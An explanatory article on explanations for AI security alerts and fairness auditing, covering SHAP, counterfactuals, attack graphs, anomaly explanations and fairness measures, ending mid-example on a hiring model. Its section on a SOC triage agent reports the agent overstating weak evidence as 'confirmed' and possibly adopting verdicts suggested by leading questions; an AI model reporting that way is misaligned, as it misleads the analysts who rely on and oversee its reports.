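# Explanations for checking AI security alerts and finding bias in AI models

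## Alerts, ethics reviews and explanations: the basic ideas

An explanation of an AI model's output is information, provided with the output, about why the model gave it. For example, when a security product marks a file as malicious, the explanation might list the features of the file that raised its score. Security analysts and ethics officers particularly need to notice when a model is wrong. Analysts check whether an alert points to a real attack, and ethics officers check whether a model treats some groups of people unfairly. Explanations are useful to them only if they make better decisions with an explanation than with the output alone, which has been harder to establish than it might seem.

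### The analyst and the ethics officer

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. An alert is a notice from a detection system that a file, message or activity may be malicious. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research since 2015, describes how SOCs usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts do triage, which means quickly deciding which alerts are real and need action. Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that Tier 1 passes to them, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and search for threats on their own initiative. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, cites a triage rate from earlier literature of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes per alert.

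An ethics officer, whatever their job title, judges a whole model and may spend days on it. The officer checks whether the model disadvantages people over thousands of decisions because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity for which law or policy forbids unequal treatment. A single strange decision is weak evidence, so the officer uses fairness measures to compare groups. Even after the protected attribute is deleted from the data, the model may still use a proxy, a feature that indirectly carries information about the attribute, as a postcode can for ethnicity. When the officer finds a problem, the model maintainer, who trains, monitors and corrects the model, usually fixes it.

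An earlier survey of explanations in security (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022, *SoK*) similarly distinguishes model users, who act on the output of a deployed model, from model designers, who use explanations to check whether the model works as intended. Ethics officers are not in either group, but their work resembles the designers' because both look for faulty patterns rather than single faulty verdicts. Of the security studies in the survey, 58% supported model users and about 22% supported designers. Only 14% tested the explanations on users.

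### Why alerts need checking

Most alerts are not attacks, even when the detector is good. In an invented example, a detection system checks 10,000 files in one day, and 10 of them are malicious. The system catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Illustration | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
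| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The analysts receive about 109 alerts, of which 9, or one in twelve, are real. The other 100 are false positives, harmless items that the system flagged as malicious. The one malicious file that the system missed is a false negative, and nobody in triage will see it because it produced no alert. At 12 alerts an hour, one person would need about nine hours to work through the queue.

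The culprit is the base rate, the share of all files that are malicious in the first place. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the problem:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{P(\text{attack})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{attack})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{attack}) + P(\text{no attack})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

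With the figures above, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. Catching all ten malicious files would raise it only to 9%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector missed nothing, one false alarm per thousand harmless records meant only about 2% of alarms were real, and he expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore every alarm.

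Measurements from a working SOC are more extreme than the illustration. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre's tools produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, and about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. The data come from one research network that is unusually open to outside connections, so the exact figures will not apply to a bank or a ministry.

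The rest of those alerts were not simply mistakes. At least 27% came from attack attempts that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the detector correctly matched a suspicious event but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it, such as an old system that still needs an outdated version of Java. SOC staff had already told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives* (2022), that benign triggers make up most of what the staff call false positives. Benign triggers limit what an explanation can do. It can show the analyst that the old Java version set off the alert, but it can't show why the organisation still uses that version unless someone has given the model that information as an input.

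Reading 24,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 2,000 hours, so a team of nine cannot read that many in a day. SOCs therefore also use AI models to filter and rank the alerts that other tools raise. The "AI verdict" that an analyst checks may be the alert itself or a second model's judgement of it.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model as a whole. An analyst checking a single alert needs a local explanation. An ethics officer will usually start with a global one, then look at individual cases to find out what causes a pattern.

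The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the model's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method called SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the score. One adds the features one at a time, notes how far the score moves when a given feature arrives, and averages that movement over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, the share of feature *i* is

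$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that does not include *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are available. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Another invented example, with only two features, shows how this works. Suppose a model scores files from 0 to 1. Feature A is that the file contacts an unknown server, and feature B is that it lacks a valid signature. The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both.

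| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The starting value of 0.10 and the two shares add up to 0.80, the full score. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of assigning shares that meets three conditions: the starting value and the shares add up to the full score, absent features get a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

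The 0.45 is easy to misread, because A adds only 0.30 on its own but removing it would lower the score by 0.60. Much of the score comes from the two features occurring together, and SHAP splits that joint effect equally between them, so an analyst who sees only the two shares cannot tell that the combination mattered. Few real models accept a blank for a missing feature, so SHAP uses the model's average output over values the feature might have had. With 20 features there are more than a million groups to evaluate, so software often estimates the shares. One common shortcut treats the features as independent, but that assumption fails whenever the inputs include both a protected attribute and its proxy, which is the case an ethics officer cares about most.

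LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its shares are the linear model's coefficients. Unlike SHAP's shares, they don't necessarily add up to the actual score.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. In the model above, removing A lowers the score to 0.20 and removing B lowers it to 0.40. If the model flags every file that scores 0.50 or more, either change would have cleared the file. The counterfactuals therefore treat A and B equally, although the attribution gives A much more weight, and both describe the model correctly. For an ethics officer, a counterfactual can be quite direct evidence, because if changing only an applicant's recorded sex reverses the decision, the model is using sex.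 An unchanged decision is much weaker evidence that the model ignores sex, since it may still be using a proxy.

A system can show similar past cases and their outcomes instead of breaking the score down into its parts. For instance, it might show five earlier files with the same behaviour, four of which were harmless. This suits how people reason from precedent, but it is only as good as the similarity measure and the old labels.

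Whole-model summaries either rank features by their importance across all cases or replace a complicated model with a small decision tree that roughly reproduces its outputs. They suit the ethics officer's question, but a feature that matters a great deal for 2% of applicants may rank near the bottom overall.

A rationale is a written justification that a language model gives for its verdict, and agents that triage alerts commonly supply one. SHAP calculates its shares from the model's own scores, whereas a rationale is text that the model generates, so it can be fluent and plausible without describing what produced the verdict. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation of any kind describes what drove the output.

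### Separating the explanation from the verdict

If analysts who receive an AI verdict and an explanation get more alerts right than analysts who work alone, the verdict by itself could account for the whole gain. To find out whether the explanation helped, an experimenter needs three conditions: the person sees only the case data, the data and the AI verdict, or the data, the verdict and the explanation. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, tested explanations on fraud analysts and argued in *How can I choose an explainer?* that such tests need at least these three stages.

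Only a comparison of the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. If accuracy were 70% for people alone, 82% with the verdict and 81% with the explanation added, comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 11 points, although the explanation had, if anything, lowered it by a point. The first condition is still useful because it can show whether people would have done better without any AI.

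Several other papers separate the effect of the model's score from the effect of an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) states one hypothesis about adding the model's score to the data and another about adding an explanation to the score. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, showed the model's confidence score in every task and SHAP values in only some of them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same contrast to define the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in a person's accuracy with and without it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) includes both baselines in its own design, but it sums up earlier work as showing gains over "AI prediction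 alone or not showing any assistance", which combines two different findings.

The design needs some changes for ethics officers, who don't confirm or reject a single verdict. The fair comparison is between officers who have the model's outputs and the results for each group, and officers who also have explanations.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Even with the right comparison, measuring only accuracy can mislead. Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures as the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that people followed. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, which the paper measures as the share of right verdicts that people did not follow. In the following invented example, an AI gives a yes-or-no verdict on 100 alerts and is right about 80 of them.

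| Illustration | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Right verdicts rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Verdict and explanation | 4 | 16 | 80 |

Average accuracy is unchanged, but the explanation has changed behaviour considerably. Overreliance fell from 60% to 20%, while underreliance rose from 10% to 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kinds of errors involved, because dismissing a real attack usually does far more harm than spending five minutes on a harmless file. In the earlier illustration, an analyst who dismissed all 109 alerts unread would be right 92% of the time but would miss every attack the system had caught.

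How often people follow the AI is also a poor guide to how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. At that rate, all of the person's decisions are correct if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third are correct if they accept all the wrong ones and reject half of the right ones.

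Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme that counts only cases where a person first decided correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The scheme excludes people who made the same mistake as the AI from the start, because nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI. The measure in *From Text to Trust* includes these cases, so overreliance rates from the two approaches are not comparable. Other studies avoid this problem by not measuring reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some test only whether a person and an AI together are more accurate than the person alone, which doesn't show what kind of errors occur or, where there are explanations, what separate effect they have.

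In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases. Twenty of them used novices, who may rely on a verdict quite differently from an analyst who has closed thousands of alerts or an officer who knows the history of the model under review.

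## How an analyst checks an alert with an explanation

An explanation mainly helps an analyst decide where to look first. The analyst still does most of the checking in the file, the sender's details and the logs.

### A flagged PDF, from detection to closure

In this invented example, an email scanner examines a two-page PDF addressed to an organisation's purchasing department. The scanner's model scores files in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a file is malicious divided by the probability that it is harmless. A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a positive score means the file is more likely to be malicious than harmless. Feature contributions can be added on this scale, which makes it convenient for attribution methods such as SHAP.

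| Illustration | Contribution | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Embedded script | +1.8 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Automatic action on opening | +1.5 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Few pages | +0.4 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Known signer | −0.5 | 1.2 | **0.77** |

The last step converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.77$$

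The running probabilities depend on the order of the rows, so the jump from 0.45 to 0.79 doesn't measure how important the automatic action was. The contributions in the second column are the figures to compare.

The scanner flags every file that scores above 0.50, so it holds the message and puts an alert in the queue. A Tier 1 analyst opens the alert and sees that the script and the automatic action supply 3.3 of the 3.7 points that pushed the score up, so the analyst extracts and reads the script. The PDF is an order form, and the script adds up the order lines and fills in today's date. It doesn't start other programs, save files or contact a server. The automatic action is the instruction that runs this script when someone opens the form. The two contributions therefore have the same harmless cause, although the table lists them as separate evidence.

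The analyst also has to check the signature, which lowered the score. It is valid, the certificate belongs to a regular supplier, and nobody has changed the file since it was signed. But a criminal who had broken into the supplier's systems could sign a malicious file in the same way, so the analyst checks the sender too. The message came from the supplier's usual mail server, and a colleague in purchasing confirms that she asked for the form. The logs show that she opened an earlier form with the identical script last month, and that her PDF reader started no other program and made no unusual connection. If nobody had ever opened such a form, the logs would contain no evidence either way, and the analyst would need to open the file on an isolated machine and watch what it did. The analyst can check the page count later, because it contributed only 0.4 and many harmless files are short.

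The analyst closes the alert as a false positive and records the evidence. The file did have a script that ran on opening, as the model detected, so this is also a benign trigger. The report to the model maintainer should include the file, its score, the contributions and what the script does. The maintainer can then look for other order forms that the model wrongly flags and add them to the training data as harmless, or give the model a feature that separates scripts that calculate from scripts that start programs. Lowering the weight of all scripts would be quicker, but it would also help attackers who hide code in forms.

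### What the contributions leave open

If the attribution is correct, it shows what moved the score, but not whether the file is malicious. Suppose an attacker had stolen the supplier's signing key and sent a two-page PDF with a script that downloaded a password stealer. The model checks only whether a script is present, not what it does, so the score and all the contributions would be the same. An analyst could tell the two files apart by reading the script, but not from the explanation.

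The score of 0.77 is also not necessarily the chance that this file is malicious. The starting value of −2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Suppose that 12% of the files in the training data were malicious, but only one in a thousand is malicious in the organisation's own mail. The log-odds of one in a thousand are about −6.9. Adding the four contributions, which total 3.2, gives −3.7, or a probability of about 2.4%. This is the base-rate problem again, and an analyst can't see it from the list of contributions.

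How useful an attribution is also depends on what the features describe. For *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) worked with the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology, where a model sorts groups of network alerts into "important" and "irrelevant". The SOC's analysts named five features they considered decisive. One is the ID number of the rule that fired. The other four describe how common the alert is: how many times a day the rule fires, how much the alerts resemble others, whether a clustering program treated them as outliers, and how often the same rule appears among similar alerts.

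These are sensible reasons to put an alert at the top of a queue, but an analyst who learns that an alert is important because it is rare still doesn't know what the traffic contained. The analyst also can't conclude that an alert labeled "irrelevant" is a false positive, because the label also covers real but low-priority threats, such as frequent scans for old vulnerabilities.

### Attack graphs and similar past events

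An analyst could judge the PDF mostly on its own, but many attacks consist of steps that look minor until someone puts them in order. Analysts often can't skip minor alerts, because contracts may require them to review every alert, as Nadeem and colleagues point out in their survey of explanations in security. Some methods therefore explain an alert using the events around it.

*SAGE* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2021) presented an earlier tool that builds attack graphs from alerts. The tool drops repeated alerts and groups the rest into episodes, which are bursts of alerts that probably come from a single action by the attacker. Each episode has a start and end time, a targeted service, and an attack stage, such as scanning or stealing data. The tool puts the episodes in order for each pair of attacker and victim and learns which sequences tend to end in a severe stage. It then draws a separate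 graph for each victim and each severe outcome. The nodes are episodes, their shapes show severity, and the lines between them show the order in time.

The researchers tested SAGE on 330,270 alerts from a competition in which six student teams attacked the network of a fictitious car company. SAGE reduced the alerts to 93 graphs with about 22 nodes each. The team-by-team counts show that most of this reduction came from removing repeated alerts, which left about 71,000 before the graphs were built. The graphs show how the remaining alerts might fit together.

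The order of events doesn't prove that one step caused the next, or that any step succeeded. For example, when a graph includes data theft, Nadeem, Verwer and Yang advise checking other data sources to see whether any data actually left the network.

*Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (Băbălău and Nadeem, 2024) presents a later version that updates the graphs as new alerts arrive and predicts the attacker's next step. In 30-minute interviews, the researchers showed it to six analysts at Northwave, a security company that also supplied some of the alerts. All six correctly reconstructed the attack from a graph they had never seen. One said that a single alert about stolen login details would normally pass for a false positive, but that the steps leading up to it suggested a compromised machine. An attribution for that alert alone would not show the analyst those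 earlier steps.

The forecast had a stronger effect. When the analysts saw only a series of low-severity scans, they all advised scanning the victim's machine, closing unnecessary ports and making sure its software was up to date. When they also saw a forecast that the attacker would manipulate data next, with a probability of 87.5%, they advised isolating the machine and checking whether anyone had altered sensitive data. They were more inclined to act when the displayed probability was higher.

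A forecast needs checking too, just like the original verdict. In tests on the competition data, when the next step was severe, the best version of the method had the correct attack stage among its top three guesses 58% of the time. The interviews show that analysts respond to forecasts, but not whether their responses are right. A wrong response can disrupt people's work, for example by disconnecting a machine they are using.

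*DEEPCASE*, a 2022 paper by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, starts from the problem that one event is often not enough to judge a threat. Its system, DeepCASE, compares a new event and its context with earlier ones. According to the survey by Nadeem and colleagues, the system uses a neural network to learn how strongly events are connected, and it puts events with similar connections in the same cluster. Analysts examine a sample from each new cluster and any events that don't fit any cluster. For instance, if a strange login follows a password reset and a new phone registration, the cluster might contain similar logins by other employees who had simply replaced their phones.

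An analyst can check such a match by opening the earlier cases and comparing them with the new one. It also matters who judged the earlier cases and on what evidence. If an analyst wrongly passed the sampled event as harmless, and the SOC applied that judgement to the entire cluster, the error would spread to events nobody had read. An attacker could also get malicious activity matched to harmless cases by imitating a harmless routine.

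### Explaining an anomaly or a network intrusion

Some detectors are trained only on normal activity and raise an alert when something deviates from it. Because their training data contains no attacks, they can't show the analyst which attack an event resembles. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes explaining the deviation by finding a similar version of the event that the model would classify as normal.

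One of the detectors they used, Kitsune, computes more than 100 statistics for each network packet and then tries to reconstruct them from a compressed version. It has learned to do this well for normal traffic, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alert. DeepAID looks for a reference *x*\* close to the flagged event *x*° by solving

$$\min_{x^*}\; \lVert x^* - x^\circ \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert x^* - x^\circ \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{E}(x^*) < t$$

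The first term is the distance between the two, and the second is the number of features that differ. The value λ sets the penalty for each additional difference, *E* is the reconstruction error, and *t* is the threshold for an alert. In practice, the program starts near the flagged event, adjusts the features step by step, and resets those with little effect to their original values. The analyst then sees a short list of differences (five in the paper's examples), which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

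In one example, an infected device was searching its local network for other machines. It had sent roughly 100,000 packets in the time window, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and the packets were almost identical in length. An expert read this as a scan. In another example, packets from a remotely controlled device were much shorter than in the reference, and the expert connected this with short commands.

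Both readings are plausible, but the researchers assumed that the expert already knew which attack had taken place. An analyst with a new alert has to infer what happened from the explanation, and a backup program might also send many packets of equal length. The reference is a set of values that the model accepts, and there may never have been a real connection like it. The next step is therefore to find out which program sent the packets and compare them with that machine's traffic on an ordinary day.

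DeepAID was more clearly useful when the detector was wrong. Some false positives had extremely high errors, and the explanations traced them to statistics about how packet lengths in the two directions varied together. One was a correlation coefficient of about 10²⁸, although the maximum possible value is 1. The researchers inspected Kitsune's code and found that it approximated these statistics. After they replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, false positives fell from 1,556 to 79, while correctly detected malicious items fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. An analyst could have noticed the impossible number, but fixing the cause required access to the code. Nadeem and colleagues accordingly list DeepAID among the methods that assume a model's user and designer are the same person, although the two often work in different departments or even organisations.

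When a network intrusion detector raises an alert, the analyst must also decide what to block. In a presentation of *xNIDS*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a detector that outputs a score of 0.2 and the label "malicious", which doesn't tell an operator whether to block one connection or the entire machine. Their method explains the detection and turns the explanation into defence rules. One of the four authors worked for Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products.

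Wei and colleagues had to deal with two properties of network data that general-purpose methods often handle badly. A detector may judge a packet partly by earlier packets, so the cause of an alert may lie outside the packet that triggered it. A packet's features also depend on each other, which SHAP ignores when it takes the shortcut of treating them as independent.

A proposed rule is easier to act on than a list of contributions, but more dangerous if it is wrong. Before switching it on, an analyst can run it against a week of ordinary traffic and count the legitimate connections it would have blocked. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) proposes EXP-SEC, which aims to explain intrusion alerts in line with what analysts already know about their field.

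Familiar terms would help, but analysts would still need time to learn any new display. Nadeem and colleagues mention in their survey that analysts could take a full day to get used to a fairly simple tool that plotted reconstruction errors and listed the top anomalies.

### Agents that investigate and write a rationale

A language-model agent does part of the analyst's investigation. It reads the alert, chooses which logs and databases to query, and writes a report with a verdict and a rationale. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, February 2026) describes such an agent for a university SOC. Researchers on the project had worked there as entry-level analysts and spent much of their time moving information between tools.

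The team ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on local machines so that sensitive data would stay inside the organisation. The agent's instructions require it to include all raw log data and tool outputs in separate sections of the report, and the system records each query. The analyst can follow the investigation step by step and ask the agent to continue it.

In one case, a detection rule had linked encrypted traffic from the university to a domain used by a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access. The agent found the connection in the network logs and looked up the domain on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus engines. It then traced the university's public address to an internal address, and from there to a device and its owner. It concluded that the device was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. The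 researchers present the case as a success.

Other automated systems give the analyst less to inspect. Banstola and colleagues mention AACT, a 2025 system that learns from analysts' earlier decisions and suppresses alerts it predicts to be benign. It reduced the workload of one SOC by more than 60%. But if it suppresses a real attack, the analyst sees neither the alert nor a rationale to check. Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, also described in 2025, classifies alerts and recommends what to do about them. The recommendations help the analyst plan a response, but they aren't evidence that the classification was correct.

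An analyst can check whether a product supports its reports with evidence by picking a factual claim from one of them and trying to reach the log entry behind it. The product should also show the exact query and time range. If the claim links only to another summary, the analyst has to repeat the investigation to check it.

### Verifying a rationale

Even a good report needs checking, as the backdoor case shows. The analyst should first open the cited evidence and compare it with the report's wording. The agent called the domain a "confirmed" command server, but on VirusTotal 17 of 95 engines had flagged the domain and none had flagged the IP address. That is good reason for suspicion, but it is weak support for "confirmed". The alert also described traffic to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An entry from one log shows port 443, but the sample entry from another shows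 port 80. The port 80 entry may record a different connection, but the analyst should find out before quoting it as proof.

Next, the analyst should rerun the important queries in the original tools, paying particular attention to addresses and times. In this case, the alert used Coordinated Universal Time, and the log that connected addresses to devices used US Eastern Time, five hours behind. The agent matched the times correctly. Networks often reassign internal addresses, so a query that was five hours off could have identified another device, and the SOC might have isolated the wrong person's laptop. The analyst can also widen the time range a little to see whether the suspicious connections began before the alert or continue on days when nothing else is wrong.

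The hardest part is noticing what the agent left out, since a report can lack important evidence even if every entry in it is correct. This happened with another alert, which warned of a possible SQL injection, an attempt to insert database commands into a web request. The agent relied on the detection rule and on VirusTotal, classified the request as malicious, and recommended isolating the web server. The analyst then told it to examine the traffic itself. The request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, which the rule had mistaken for a database function. The agent found no database commands in the request and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

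An analyst could have caught this omission by asking, before reading the rationale, what evidence would settle the alert. For a suspected SQL injection, that evidence is the content of the request, which the first investigation had not checked. The log of the agent's queries makes such gaps easier to see. The instructions printed in the paper tell the agent to inspect the content of web requests and to avoid relying too much on VirusTotal, but it is unclear whether the researchers added this before or after the mistake. Either way, the agent may not follow every instruction it is given.

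The wording of a follow-up request can also affect the agent's verdict. An analyst who writes "Show me the content of the request" is asking for evidence, while one who writes "Isn't this a false positive?" is suggesting an answer that the agent may simply adopt. If the agent changes its verdict, the analyst should look for the new fact that justified the change, which here was the filename.

This routine tests whether the claims in the rationale are true, but not whether they led to the agent's verdict (faithfulness). Truth matters more for closing one alert, because the model can be wrong about the file even when an attribution describes the model faithfully. A log entry cited in an unfaithful rationale can still prove an attack. The model maintainer also needs to know what caused an error in order to prevent the next one.

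Checking takes time, which could cancel out the time the agent saves. Banstola and colleagues handled eight alerts both with and without the agent and report an average time saving of about 40%. The order made a large difference because the person already knew the case the second time. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each alert. The four alerts first handled manually took about 16 minutes on average, and the four first handled with the agent took about 10. However, these were different alerts, and the researchers timing themselves had built the tool. They also never tested the agent's verdict without its rationale, so it is unclear how much of the saving, if any, came from the explanation.

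## How an ethics officer finds and fixes bias before and after release

An ethics officer first chooses which groups to compare and how to measure the difference between them, then measures the outcomes. If one group does worse, the officer uses explanations to look for a cause, and the model maintainer changes the data or the model. The officer then repeats the measurements, and the organisation decides whether to release the model. After release, the officer keeps measuring outcomes. Explanations mainly help with the search for a cause, because the officer can measure outcomes without them.

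### Choosing groups and measures

The officer usually groups people by the protected attributes that matter for the decision, such as sex, age and ethnicity. The officer should also check combinations of these attributes, since a model can treat women and older people acceptably on average but still reject most older women. Each combination contains fewer people, though, so its figures are less reliable.

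*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures. The table lists five that suit a hiring model. "Selected" means the model recommends an interview, and "qualified" means the applicant would do the job well.

| Measure | What the officer compares |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | The share of each group that the model selects, one minus the other |
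| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group |
| Equal error rates | The share of qualified applicants the model rejects, and the share of unqualified applicants it selects |
| Predictive parity | The share of selected applicants who are qualified |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about one applicant before and after a change of protected attribute |

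In symbols, let Ŷ = 1 stand for a selected applicant, *Y* = 1 for a qualified one, *a* for the most favoured group and *b* for another group. The first two measures are

$$\text{difference} = P(\hat{Y}=1\mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1\mid b), \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid a)}$$

Equal error rates require

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,a) = P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

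*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) also uses equal opportunity, a weaker condition that covers only the qualified applicants (*y* = 1).

The usual warning level for the impact ratio is 0.8. This figure comes from US employment guidelines of 1978, which used it as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. An employer could still justify a lower ratio. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) therefore overstate the law in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* when they write that a ratio below 0.8 is discrimination under US law.

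Equal error rates and predictive parity are harder to measure because they depend on who is qualified, and nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Officers often have to judge who was qualified by past hiring decisions. If managers turned down good candidates from one group, a model that copies those managers will appear accurate.

To test counterfactual fairness, Verheyden and colleagues change only the recorded attribute and count how many recommendations change. A stricter version also changes everything the attribute would have influenced, such as time out of work after having children. This catches proxies that the simple test misses, but it requires a theory of what causes what, which people can reasonably disagree about.

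Several free toolkits, including Fairlearn, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, calculate measures of bias. The officer or a data scientist supplies the model's decisions, each person's group and, where available, the true outcomes. More specialised tools help search for causes. FairVis looks for disadvantaged combinations of attributes, while Silva and D-BIAS draw graphs of how the attributes may influence one another. A person still has to choose the measure that suits the decision. Verheyden and colleagues found that people can use such a tool to spot the worst-off group without necessarily understanding the measures.

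### Why the measures conflict

A model usually cannot pass every test for bias. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But it selects 45 applicants from group A and 31 from group B, so it fails a test that requires equal selection rates.

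| Illustration | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 7 |
| Total selected (of 100) | 45 | 31 |
| Share of selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The impact ratio is 31/45, or 0.69, which is below the warning level. Predictive parity fails as well. To select 45 people from group B, the model would have to select 14 more. Even if these included all six remaining qualified applicants, the other eight would be unqualified, and the model would then select 21% of unqualified applicants in group B but only 10% in group A.

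The general rule follows from writing a group's selection rate as *qt* + (1 − *q*)*u*, where *q* is the share of the group that is qualified, *t* is the share of qualified applicants selected and *u* is the share of unqualified applicants selected. If *t* and *u* are the same for both groups, the difference between the selection rates is

$$(q_A - q_B)(t - u)$$

Here the difference is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. It is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* equals *u*, in which case the model doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

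Counterfactual fairness can conflict with the group measures too. An organisation could raise the impact ratio by requiring a score of 0.60 from men and 0.55 from women. A woman who scored 0.57 would then get an interview, but the same application from a man would be rejected. Conversely, a model that isn't given the applicant's sex passes the simple counterfactual test even if its impact ratio is low.

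The officer should choose the fairness measure before seeing the results and write down why, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever one makes the model look best. If the main concern is that good candidates lose out, equal opportunity is a sensible choice. If the officer suspects that the records of who was "qualified" are biased, comparing selection rates is safer because it doesn't use those records.

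### A hiring model before release

In another invented example, a model scores job applications from 0 to 1, and recruiters interview everyone above a cut-off. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 30% of the men and 21% of the women score above the cut-off. The demographic parity difference is 9 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70. The officer can tell from these figures, without using any explanation, that there is something to investigate.

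To find out where the difference comes from, the officer can use the fact that SHAP's shares add up to the score. For any applicant *x*,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

where φ₀ is the starting value and φᵢ(*x*) is the share of feature *i*. Averaging this over the men and over the women, then subtracting, removes the starting value because it is the same for everyone:

$$\bar{f}_{\text{men}} - \bar{f}_{\text{women}} = \sum_i \left(\bar{\phi}_{i,\text{men}} - \bar{\phi}_{i,\text{women}}\right)$$

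The difference in mean score therefore equals the sum of the differences in mean attribution. In the example, the starting value is 0.40, and the mean score is 0.46 for men and 0.34 for women.

| Illustration | Mean share, men | Mean share, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Postcode | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| All other features | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
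| Total | +0.06 | −0.06 | **0.12** |

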